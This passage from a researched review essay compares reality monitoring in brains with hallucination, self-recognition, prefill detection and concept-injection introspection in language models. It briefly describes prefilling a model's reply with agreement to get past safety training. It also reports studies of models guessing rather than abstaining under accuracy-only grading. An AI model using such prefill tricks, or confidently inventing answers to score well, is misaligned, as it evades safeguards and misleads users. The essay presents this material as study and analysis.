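$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{model}}}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

Here $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ is how often the image occurs in the real data and $p_{\text{model}}(x)$ is how often the generator produces it. If the generator stays fixed, each image adds its own separate amount to the total:

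$$p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_{\text{model}}(x)\log(1-D(x))$$

This amount is largest where its slope with respect to $D(x)$ is zero:

$$\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{D(x)} = \frac{p_{\text{model}}(x)}{1-D(x)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_{\text{model}}(x)}$$

Suppose an image makes up 3 in 10,000 of the real data and 1 in 10,000 of the generator's output. The discriminator's best estimate of the probability that the image is real is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. If the generator starts producing it 9 times in 10,000, the estimate falls to 0.25, although the image hasn't changed. A perfect generator produces every image as often as it appears in the real data, so the estimate is always 0.5 and the discriminator does no better than chance. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that matching the real data in this way is the generator's only optimum, assuming networks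 of unlimited capacity.

The discriminator therefore checks an image's origin. It doesn't check whether the image shows anything that exists, so if the real data include paintings of dragons, a well-painted dragon will pass. The discriminator is also used only in training. Afterwards, the software runs the generator alone to produce an image, and nothing rejects a bad result.

### Gershman's proposal

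In *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, Samuel Gershman proposes that the brain learns in a similar way. The generator would be the pathways at the back of the brain that interpret sensory input and produce imagery. The discriminator would be the anterior prefrontal cortex, which memory researchers link to reality monitoring. People would experience something as real when the discriminator accepts it. Gershman uses this to explain why wallpaper at the edge of your vision seems sharp, even though your eyes pick up little detail there, while the wallpaper behind your head doesn't seem visible at all. In his account, the brain can convincingly simulate what is at the edge of your vision, but not what is behind your head.

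The proposal also attributes delusions to two faults, much like Hirstein's two errors in confabulation. A faulty generator would produce abnormal content, and a faulty discriminator would accept it. Gershman cites patients whose bodies no longer respond differently to familiar faces. People with Capgras delusion, who believe that impostors have replaced their relatives, seem to have a similar problem, but the patients Gershman cites form no such belief. This supports the idea of two separate faults, though the second need not be in a discriminator that trains a generator.

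This training is the distinctive part of the theory, but evidence for it is missing. Scans that show prefrontal activity when people judge a memory's source fit any theory in which that region helps with the judgment. Gershman suggests a better test, which is whether patients with prefrontal damage or schizophrenia make characteristic errors when they learn statistical patterns. The theory predicts these errors because a brain with a damaged discriminator should treat imagined things as real data and gradually learn a distorted picture of the world. How neurons could carry out this kind of learning is an open problem, and Gershman calls the discussion "rampantly speculative".

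Another difficulty is that, mathematically, a perfect generator would leave people unable to tell imagination from perception, yet healthy adults tell them apart fairly well. Either the brain's generator never gets that good, or the discriminator has information besides the content, such as the traces of mental work in Johnson's account. The second explanation is plausible, but it would make the brain's discriminator quite different from one that receives only the finished image.

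### Adversarial dreaming

Deperrois, Petrovici and colleagues (2021), in *Learning cortical representations through perturbed and adversarial dreaming*, built a working model of a related idea. Their network has a pathway that turns images into compact codes and another that turns codes back into images. It goes through three phases:

- While awake, it learns to reconstruct real images and to label them as external. It also stores their codes as memories.
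- In non-REM sleep, it replays one memory at a time, covers parts of the resulting image and learns to recover the original code.
- In REM sleep, it mixes two memories with random noise and generates a new image. The discriminator learns to label this image as internal, while the generator learns to make images that it labels as external.

The researchers trained the network on small photographs of objects and of house numbers. They tested how well a simple classifier could identify what was in a new image from the network's code for it. Accuracy reached about 59% for the objects and 79% for the house numbers. Without the REM phase, the network learned much more slowly and its final accuracy was well below these figures. Without the non-REM phase, accuracy was lower on partly hidden images.

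Generating images that a discriminator might accept as real can help a network learn useful categories. Mixing memories, which was supposed to make the REM phase dreamlike, mattered less than the theory implies. Replaying single memories without noise did worse than combining mixed memories with noise, but noise alone worked about as well as the combination.

The model also doesn't explain why dreams are strange. Its images became more realistic with training, but the measure of realism mainly captures texture and other fine detail. Deperrois and colleagues acknowledge that a flying dog could score well, and that capturing the logic of a dream would require a model that generates sequences of events.

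The model's critic stays active in REM sleep, whereas Hobson's theory would suggest that it switches off. It learns to recognise dreams as internal while dreamers take them to be real. Deperrois and colleagues suggest that only lucid dreamers have conscious access to the "internal" label. On this account, a brain could contain the right signal without the person being able to use it.

The simulation suggests that adversarial dreaming would be useful, but experiments are needed to show whether real brains learn this way. The model's most specific prediction is that the same activity in the visual system should change connections in opposite directions during wakefulness and REM sleep. Deperrois and colleagues propose testing this by recording and stimulating neurons in mice. They also propose looking for cells that respond differently to external and internal images.

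### Models that learn without a discriminator

Language models and diffusion models don't need a discriminator. A language model learns to assign higher probability to the next token in real text. A diffusion model, the type that generates many of today's AI images, learns to predict the noise that researchers have added to real images. It then creates a new image by starting with noise and removing it step by step. Basic training for both types uses real examples and doesn't require the model to judge its own output, and basic sampling doesn't include a step for rejecting outputs.

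A generator can still supply the material for a critic. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Discriminative Optimization*, start with two copies of an image model. They freeze one and use it to make fakes, then train the other so that this ratio works as a discriminator:

$$d(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{new}}(x)+p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

It has the same form as the best discriminator, with the new copy's probabilities in place of the real data's. On one set of large images, this extra training reduced a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 1.96 to 1.26. But the critic again affects only training, and the improved model generates images by the same procedure as before.

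Chatbots do have a critic in later training, when people or other models rate their answers. This critic may not reward truth, since human raters prefer answers that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out. It also doesn't normally check an answer before a user sees it.

### Why probable text can be false

A language model can score any text, including its own, by multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the text's tokens. The score measures how likely such text is to appear, which makes it closer to a plausibility check than a truth check, so a low score may not be a good warning that an answer is false.

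For example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". The real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". Someone who knew only Kalai's field would have no reason to prefer the real one. A common misconception can even be more probable than the truth, because people write it more often.

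Wording also affects the score. Suppose a model assigns 60% of its probability to the right answer, split equally among six phrasings, so each gets 10%. A wrong answer with only one natural phrasing might get 15%. The most probable single reply is then wrong, even though the right answer is more probable overall.

### Kalai's bound

Kalai and colleagues connect generating false statements with failing to recognise them. They imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are false ones chosen at random. A language model can serve as the judge by accepting every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of plausible errors, with the cut-off at $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Then:

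$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

The left side is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of test statements the model misjudges. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and how often those statements occur in the real data.

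The proof considers two kinds of mistake by the judge. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model must give that statement a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, which is more than twice its share of the test. If the judge rejects a true statement, that statement is below the cut-off. A calibrated model gives the statements below the cut-off about as much total probability as they have in the real data. The true ones can have a total probability of at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the rest goes to false ones.

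In a simple example, the birthdays of 1,000 people come up equally often. A model has learned 500 of the dates and spreads its probability evenly over all 365 days for each of the other 500 people. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. The judge accepts the 500 birthdays the model has learned and rejects everything else, so it misjudges a quarter of the test. Here $\delta$ is zero, and the bound is 0.5 − 0.003, or 49.7%. The model's actual error rate is 49.9%.

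Now suppose the model answers "I don't know" for the other 500 people, and count that answer as valid. The model then makes no errors. The bound allows this because the model answers "I don't know" half the time and the training text never does, which raises $\delta$ to 0.5. This is why Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had only their initial training. Ordinary training keeps $\delta$ small, because if the statements above the cut-off had too much or too little total probability, rescaling their probabilities would improve the model's predictions.

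The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, and Kalai and colleagues expect the errors in real data to increase the model's errors. The theorem is also limited as an account of a critic. The judge is a mathematical device that nobody runs while the model is writing. Even if the judge classified every test statement correctly, the model could still produce errors, because the theorem gives only a lower bound on the error rate. The judge uses only the model's output probabilities, so the theorem doesn't show whether the model's internal activity carries better information about truth.

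### Facts that appear only once

The bound is most informative about arbitrary facts, which a model can't predict from any pattern. For these, Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea comes from Alan Turing's method of using the number of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much of the population the sample missed.

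The exact bound subtracts several terms, including $(35+6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training examples. With a million examples, this term is about 12 percentage points, so the guaranteed minimum in the birthday example is only about 8%. With 100 million examples, the minimum is about 18%.

This result extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, which didn't allow for questions or "I don't know". According to *Innovation* (2026), a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates under the earlier framework whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. A true statement from elsewhere would count as a hallucination, so the framework fits the three checks only loosely.

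The bound also explains little about invented references, one of the best-known kinds of error. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note that publications usually appear many times in training data, which should make the bound low. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

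### Does grading reward guessing?

Trained chatbots still guess when they could avoid errors by saying "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right improves the expected score. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

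One proposal is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and abstaining scores 0, the break-even point is 75% confidence. Someone who is 60% sure expects to lose 0.6 points by answering and should abstain, while someone who is 80% sure expects to gain 0.2 points.

The 2026 paper tests four models with a simple rejection step. Each model answered a factual question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The table gives the results for 4,326 questions. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

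| Model | Right answers, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

All four models made far fewer errors, but each would have fallen in a ranking based on accuracy. This supports the claim that such rankings discourage caution. It doesn't show that they caused the guessing in the first place, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the work, says evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations.

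Another result suggests incentives aren't the whole problem. Even when the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models without the rejection step scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. They may have learned a guessing habit that instructions don't easily override, or they may be bad at estimating their chances of being right. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the related criticism that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate them experimentally.

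A model that abstains to avoid errors also withholds some correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a simulated model that is well calibrated but wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its errors to 5%, it has to withhold 52% of its correct answers, because its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. Better grading could lead a model to use its confidence, but the model would need greater metacognitive sensitivity to avoid this loss.

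Other theorists have proved stronger limits. Xu and colleagues showed that no computable model can answer every possible question correctly, though a model can still decline to answer. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that an algorithm can generate some collections of abstract languages only if it is allowed to keep making errors forever, even if those errors become increasingly rare. These results concern what is possible in principle and are little help in predicting how often a chatbot will invent a birthday.

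### Kelly's unrestrained dreamer

The writer Kevin Kelly has a broader explanation for made-up answers. In *Dreams are the Default for Intelligence* (The Technium, 2023), he conjectures that the brain produces dreams all the time, and that sensory data and conscious attention keep them in check during the day. On this view, generative models work in much the same way but with less restraint. Kelly expects developers to manage this dreaminess but never remove it.

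Kirberg and Windt's comparison of dreams with mind wandering suggests that the waking brain also produces a lot of loosely constrained material, which fits the first half of the conjecture.

But the restraint that Kelly describes combines giving the generator input with judging its output. Sensory data give the brain's generator something to work from, and a prompt or a retrieved document does the same for a language model. The Technium compares the senses to a steady stream of prompts. Neither prompts nor the senses judge what the generator produces. Schnider's psychiatrist kept her false belief despite the evidence all around her in the hospital. People who let a daydream run freely usually still know that it is a daydream.

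The comparison with dreams also fits the errors of language models poorly. Kelly was struck by how quickly AI stories and images became surreal, but that was in early 2023, and current language models stay coherent for much longer. Their invented answers tend to be ordinary, like a birthday in the right format or a sensible title for a dissertation. Kalai's analysis explains many of these errors more simply, as cases where the model never learned the fact. A critic could stop the model from guessing someone's birthday, but the model would still need to find the date somewhere else.

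## Whether language models can tell their own words from a user's

If a chatbot could recognise a birthday in its context as its own guess, it would have a reason not to treat the date as something the user had supplied. Ranjan and colleagues tested this ability in 2026 by giving language models the word-pair task that psychologists use to study reality monitoring in people.

### The word-pair task

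On half the trials, the model received two related words and had to copy the second. On the other half, it received one word and a blank, and had to fill in its own word. It also rated how related the words were, labelled the second word "external" (supplied) or "internal" (its own), and rated its confidence in that label from 1 to 6.

The researchers tested six open models: four versions of Google's Gemma 3, and Meta's Llama 3.3 and Llama 4. They arranged the conversation in three ways:

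- In the single-turn version, the model did all four steps in one reply.
- In the chained version, it did the steps one at a time, in four consecutive replies.
- In the delayed version, it first worked through a block of 10 or 20 pairs. Only then did it see the first word of each pair again and judge where the second had come from.

Without a delay, the models made errors only on supplied words, and many of these errors began with a model miscopying the word. In the single-turn version, the smaller Gemma 3 model (12 billion parameters) replaced 63% of the supplied words with something else. When a model has swapped in its own word, there is no clearly right answer about where the word came from.

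Copying mistakes don't explain all the errors, though. In the chained version, the same model copied about 90% of the supplied words correctly, but then labeled nearly half of those as its own. Its perfect score on its own words therefore partly reflects a bias toward answering "internal".

### After a delay

In the delayed version, the models leaned the other way. The table shows the average share of correct answers across the six models.

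| Delayed test | Own words | Supplied words | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 38% | 76% | 57% |
| With feedback | 57% | 57% | 57% |

Without feedback, the models answered "external" for 76% of the supplied words, but also for 62% of their own. Most had a d' near zero, so they could barely tell the two apart. One version of Gemma 3 27B labeled all of its own words external in 376 of 400 runs. Llama 3.3 was the exception, with a d' of 2.01 after 10 pairs and 1.62 after 20.

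Ranjan and colleagues think the higher accuracy for supplied words fits Johnson's account of memory, in which outside events leave richer perceptual detail. The d' values give this little support. A model that answers "external" to nearly everything gets most supplied words right, whatever traces they left. This tendency to answer "external" resembles people's externalising bias, but people can usually tell the sources apart fairly well in such tasks.

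In the feedback condition, the researchers told the model after each answer whether it was right. On average, this removed the bias without improving overall accuracy, but some models reacted in opposite ways. In the shorter runs, Llama 3.3's d' rose to 2.28, while Gemma 3 12B's fell to −0.95. A score that far below zero means that Gemma 3 12B had some information about the source but tended to give the opposite answer. Feedback also made copying errors more common, multiplying their odds by 3.7 in the shorter runs.

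As Llama 3.3 became more accurate, its confidence became misleading. Its type 2 AUC in the shorter runs was 0.34, below the chance level of 0.5, so relying on its most confident answers would have been worse than picking answers at random. Ranjan and colleagues attribute the low score to differences in confidence between the two kinds of word. Among supplied words alone, the model's confidence became more informative with feedback. The 0.34 score also comes only from ten-question runs in which the model made at least one mistake.

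### An open-book memory test

The delayed version could be answered without memory because the conversation still contained every pair as the model had first received it, with either a word or a blank in second place. A person with the transcript could have scored 100% by scrolling up. The low scores therefore show that the models failed to look up or use a record that was available to them.

Some of the longer conversations may be an exception, because the researchers left the maximum context length at their software's default. If a conversation exceeded it, the earliest pairs would have dropped out and the model would have had to guess about them.

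The models also always chose their most probable next token (greedy decoding), whereas chatbots usually pick with some randomness. The 200 runs in each condition show how results vary with factors such as the order of the words, but not how they vary when a model answers the same prompt repeatedly. These models, which Meta and Google released in 2024 and 2025, are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and the newer models may be better at retrieving information from a long conversation.

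### Role labels

Unlike human memories, the turns in a chat transcript are labeled by speaker, but the labels helped less with the word-pair task than one might expect. The model wrote the second word in its own turn whether it had copied the word or invented it, so to tell which it had done, it had to check whether the word had already appeared in the user's turn.

In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the labels more directly. They placed each of 150 short messages in the model's turn, the user's turn or the operator's, without changing the wording, and asked the model who had written it.

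Only 7 of 25 open models recognised the messages in their own turn as their own. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" (meaning the model itself) with a probability of 0.77 for messages in its own turn and at most 0.07 for the others. Six more models processed their own turn measurably differently but didn't use this internal difference when asked who had written it. The remaining 12 did neither. Letting models reason before answering didn't help those that lacked the internal difference.

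At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Li and colleagues found eight patterns in these numbers that best separated the model's own turn from a user's. When they edited these patterns in a message from the model's turn to match the values they would have had in a user's turn, the rate of "you" answers fell to 7% or less in all seven set-ups they tested. The reverse edit led models to say they had written a user's message, though the size of this effect varied widely.

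The edits also changed the model's behaviour in a number-guessing game where nobody asked about authorship. The writer of a certain message was supposed to choose the number, and the edits changed whether the model acted as the chooser or the guesser. Models therefore don't produce the internal mark only to answer questions about themselves.

But the models recognised the label, which could be attached to text they hadn't generated. The answer "I wrote this" was wrong whenever someone else had put the words in the model's turn. A label in a transcript is more reliable than a human memory unless someone tampers with it, in which case it is worthless as evidence.

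Li and colleagues also found a different relationship with model size. Ranjan and colleagues had suggested that source judgments depend on how many parameters a model uses for each token, not on its total number, because the very large Llama 4 did no better than smaller models. Across Li's 25 models, recognition was unrelated to the parameters used per token (a correlation of 0.09) and rose somewhat with the total (0.42). The two studies used different tasks, so neither result is conclusive, but Ranjan and colleagues tested only six models from two families, which is weak evidence for a claim about size.

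### Recognising text without a label

A model might also recognise its own writing by its style, but early findings on this conflicted. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recounts that in 2024 Panickssery and colleagues found that language models had some ability to distinguish their own output from that of people and other models. In the same year, Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition, because the models they tested picked whichever answer seemed best.

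Later work suggests why the results conflict. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) tested between 13 and 21 models in several formats. Accuracy depended heavily on whether the models judged texts one at a time or in pairs, whether the text appeared in a user's or a model's turn, and what kind of task had produced it. Models also tended to claim the text they considered better as their own, so a model that writes better than the others can score well without recognising its own writing.

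*Know Thyself?* (2025) reports that most models did worse than the 90% baseline when asked whether a text was theirs, and most rarely answered yes. When asked to name which of ten models had written a text, they did little better than chance. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), however, reports very high accuracy from only a sentence or two. It contrasts models further trained as assistants with base models, which earlier studies had found unable to recognise their own text.

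Other evidence doesn't depend on asking the models. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five chat models each read its own and the other models' answers to the same 20 prompts. They measured entropy, which is low when a model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens. Every model had its lowest entropy when reading its own answers. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B and chat models with about 2 billion parameters didn't show this difference.

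This difference is real, but it doesn't require the model to remember writing the text, because it can arise merely from familiar text being easier to continue. Recognition by style doesn't require such memory either, since another program could learn to do it from samples of the model's writing. Such recognition still matters, because models that judge answers may rate their own higher.

### Disowning a prefilled word

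A prefill is text that someone else has placed in the model's turn, so the label on it is wrong. People use prefills to get around a model's safety training, for example by starting its reply with an agreement to help. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, used prefills to study whether a model can tell that it didn't choose a word.

In these experiments, which Anthropic first published in 2025, Lindsey gave Claude a sentence and asked it to say the word that came to mind. Lindsey then replaced Claude's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually answered that the word was an accident.

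An outside reader could give the same answer, since "bread" had nothing to do with the sentence. Lindsey therefore changed the model's activations while leaving the transcript alone:

1. Record the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activations for other words. The result is a pattern that stands for bread.
2. Add this pattern to the activations at the sentence that came before the prefilled word.
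3. Ask again whether the model meant to say "bread".

With the pattern injected, Claude often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Injecting the pattern for a different word, or injecting the right pattern after the prefill, didn't have the same effect. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and in Opus 4.1 it peaked slightly over halfway through the layers.

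Lindsey concludes that Claude consulted its earlier activations to decide whether it had intended the word. The two controls make this fairly convincing, because the injected pattern worked only if it matched the word and came before it. But "intention" may be too strong a term. The injection might have made bread seem relevant to the sentence, so the word no longer looked out of place. Lindsey allows for a range of possibilities, from the model working out afresh what it would have said to the model retrieving a stored prediction.

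G. and Lindsey looked for a stored intention in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and began its answer with "Haggis is". When asked to check, the model reported that someone had started its answer. They then replaced the stored activations for the user's question with those from a request to describe haggis. They could make this swap after the answer was complete, and the model then accepted the opening as its own. Before the swap, the probability of the model reporting that someone had started its answer was between 0.56 and 0.99 across five topics. Afterward, it was below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth. In all eight topics tested, the reverse swap made the model deny that answers it had freely chosen were its own.

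The researchers interpret this as a comparison between the answer and a stored intention. But the replacement activations came from a question that names haggis, so a simpler explanation is that the model treated the user as having asked about haggis after the swap. Any reader would then expect the opening. The result before the swap is harder to explain this way. Haggis is a good answer to a request for any food, so rejecting it suggests that the model had some knowledge of which food it would have chosen. Still, an outsider could guess that haggis was an unlikely choice.

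Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found that frontier models sometimes notice prefilled text, and that they often drift back towards their usual answers without mentioning it (*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, UK AI Security Institute).

### Injected concepts

Lindsey also told models that researchers could inject a "thought" into them and asked directly whether they detected one. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. The publicly released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

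An answer counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Otherwise, it could have inferred the injection from its own repeated mentions of the concept. In some failures, the concept affected the answer without the model detecting the injection. In one reply, with "ocean" injected, the model denied detecting anything and then wrote that the ocean remained calm.

The transcript was the same whether or not there was an injection, so a correct report couldn't come from reading it. But an injection could produce a correct report just by pushing the model towards answering yes. Lindsey found no such effect in Claude on unrelated questions. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) did find one in Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. An injection raised the score for "yes" almost exactly as much when the question was whether humans can breathe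 underwater without equipment as when it was whether there had been an injection.

But this bias couldn't help the model with a different task, identifying which of ten sentences had received the injection. It was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It also picked the stronger of two injections up to 83% of the time. Both abilities appeared only when the researchers injected the concept into the early layers. These results suggest that the yes-or-no question had made one ability look stronger than it was and failed to reveal another.

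### Noticing without knowing what

The 20% figure combines detecting an injection with naming the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured the two separately in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, using 821 concepts and two large open models. Qwen3-235B detected up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, but never named more than 14% correctly. When it named a specific wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 75% of the time.

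The model's wrong guesses about an injected concept were mostly common, concrete, pleasant words. If the model had partly detected the concept, those guesses should have resembled it. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models can detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and then make up the content. Models may sometimes name the concept correctly simply because the injection makes them more likely to say that word.

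The controls also suggest caution about detection itself. At one setting that worked well, the model with an injected thought answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. It answered yes more often when asked about injected thoughts, so a willingness to agree with strange suggestions doesn't explain all of the apparent detections, but it probably explains some.

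*Latent Introspection* reaches a different conclusion about content. In that study, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied in its answers that anyone had injected a concept earlier, while its internal activity showed signs of detecting it. When the prompt gave accurate information about how such introspection might work, sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms. With nine possible concepts, the model's responses carried 1.05 bits of information about which one had been injected, out of the roughly 3.2 bits needed to identify it with certainty if all nine were equally common. Lederman and Mahowald object that this doesn't separate recognising a concept from merely being more likely to say it.

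In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. Some components promote "no" as the default answer. An injection activates components in earlier layers that suppress these "no" components, and the model then answers "yes". Naming the concept depends on largely separate processes in later layers, which fits the view that detecting and naming are different abilities.

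The base model reported an injection about as often when there was none (42%) as when there was one (roughly 40%). It could tell the difference only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Later training also hid part of this ability, so the model had a fairly good signal that it mostly didn't report. When the researchers removed the activity pattern behind refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

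It is unclear whether detecting injections counts as introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect them, but asks whether the models represent their own state or just react to something irregular, as a thermostat reacts to its own temperature without representing that it has one. Macar's circuit fits either description, because a default "no" that unusual activity suppresses would produce the detections in both cases.

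### The wrong source for the right content

A model can also name an injected concept correctly but be wrong about where it came from, which is closer to a failure of reality monitoring. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, who made Gemma-3-27B report objects that weren't there, tested six models that read images. Only Gemma reliably identified injected concepts as thoughts, doing so on about a third of trials with a blank grey image. When they merely asked for the first word that came to mind, Gemma named the injected concept about 5% of the time.

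Showing the model a picture of an unrelated object cut correct reports from 35% to 3%. The model still usually named the pictured object correctly, so it hadn't lost track of the picture. It had mostly stopped reporting any injection, with detection falling from 45% to 15%.

When the prompt was paraphrased in one way, the model made the opposite mistake and reported an injected thought for 93% of object pictures when there was no injection. The "thoughts" were its own associations, such as "temptation" for an apple. An ability that depends this much on wording and on an empty picture would be of little use for monitoring an ordinary conversation.

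### Reading a text and knowing how it arose

Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if the model couldn't have inferred it from its own earlier output. By that standard, the word-pair task and the experiments on role labels don't test introspection, since an outsider with the full transcript could answer every question. Recognizing text by its style isn't introspective either, because an outsider who knew the model's style could do the same. The injection experiments with Claude and Gemma 3 27B provide evidence of access to internal states, as does the prefill experiment with Claude, where the model changed its answer although the transcript stayed the same.

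But noticing a concept that researchers injected into its internal state doesn't help a model determine who wrote the words in its context. The prefill result is closer to an origin check, because it suggests that a model can compare a word with what it had been inclined to say.

That comparison is limited because a standard model computes its activations from the text in its context, so the same tokens in the same turn produce the same activations whether the model chose them or someone typed them in. If a user prefills exactly the word that Claude would have said, nothing in the transcript or the activations can show that the user supplied it. In people, by contrast, searching for a word leaves a different memory from hearing it.

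A model can therefore determine from its activations, at most, whether it would have written something. This could help it detect a clumsy prefill, but not notice that it had invented a birthday, because an invented date is the kind of thing it would have written.

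## Detecting made-up answers from a model's uncertainty and internal activity

A model that has invented someone's birthday may give a different date if asked again. The conflict suggests that the first date was a guess, even though nothing in the transcript marked it as one. In 2023, Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar turned this idea into a measure called semantic entropy. In their 2024 paper with Jannik Kossen, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, they used it to detect made-up answers.

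### Semantic entropy

The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, letting the software pick tokens with some randomness. The main experiments used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. Farquhar's team had another language model, GPT-3.5, judge this.
3. Measure how widely the answers are spread over the groups.

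In the simplest version, $p_i$ is the share of answers in group $i$, and the semantic entropy is:

$$SE = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose a model gives someone's birthday as 3 May in five answers, 12 August in three and 9 June in two. Then:

$$SE = -(0.5\ln 0.5 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 1.03 \text{ nats}$$

The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree and ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, if all ten differ. A nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. A developer can choose a cut-off above which the software warns the user or withholds the answer.

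The second step matters because "3 May" and "She was born on May 3rd" would otherwise count as disagreement. But grouping can go wrong. When asked for the launch date of a television service, Llama 2 70B sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Both were right, but the method treated them as different answers and wrongly flagged the response as made up. A question with many correct answers, such as "Name a river in France", would also produce high entropy, even if all the model's answers were correct.

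Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. Entropy that ignored meaning scored 0.69. A third method, in which the model was shown its sampled answers and asked whether the main one was true, scored 0.70.

Those results come from models that are now several generations old, and later comparisons have been less favourable. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. On trivia questions, a simple measure of uncertainty about the next token slightly outperformed semantic entropy for both models (0.94 against 0.91, and 0.84 against 0.81), although semantic entropy did better on maths problems. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) compared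 methods on eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models. A score computed from the token probabilities of a single answer performed statistically indistinguishably from methods that sample several answers and need much more computation.

### Errors that never vary

If the model learned the wrong birthday from its training data and gives 3 May all ten times, the entropy is 0, just as it would be for a correct date that the model had learned well. Farquhar acknowledged this limit in an announcement from the University of Oxford (2024) and said that the most dangerous failures are confident and systematic.

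*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines such errors strictly. The model's most probable answer must be wrong, and 15 further random samples must all mean the same thing. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) calls repeated errors "ghosts" and varying ones "flickering". Ghosts were harder to detect than flickering errors, both from agreement between samples and from a signal recorded during a single generation. The same question could produce a ghost in one model and a flickering error in another.

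People may judge their own certainty in a similar way. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) compares sampling methods with the psychologist Asher Koriat's theory that people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree. If Koriat is right, people should also feel sure of a mistake that comes to mind every time.

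### A default "I don't know"

Measuring semantic entropy requires several complete answers. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) instead looked for a signal that appears as soon as a model reads a name. They asked two Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

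The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features were active almost exclusively on known names and others on unknown ones, across all four categories. For example, one feature responded to the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and another to the invented title "Turquoise Submarine".

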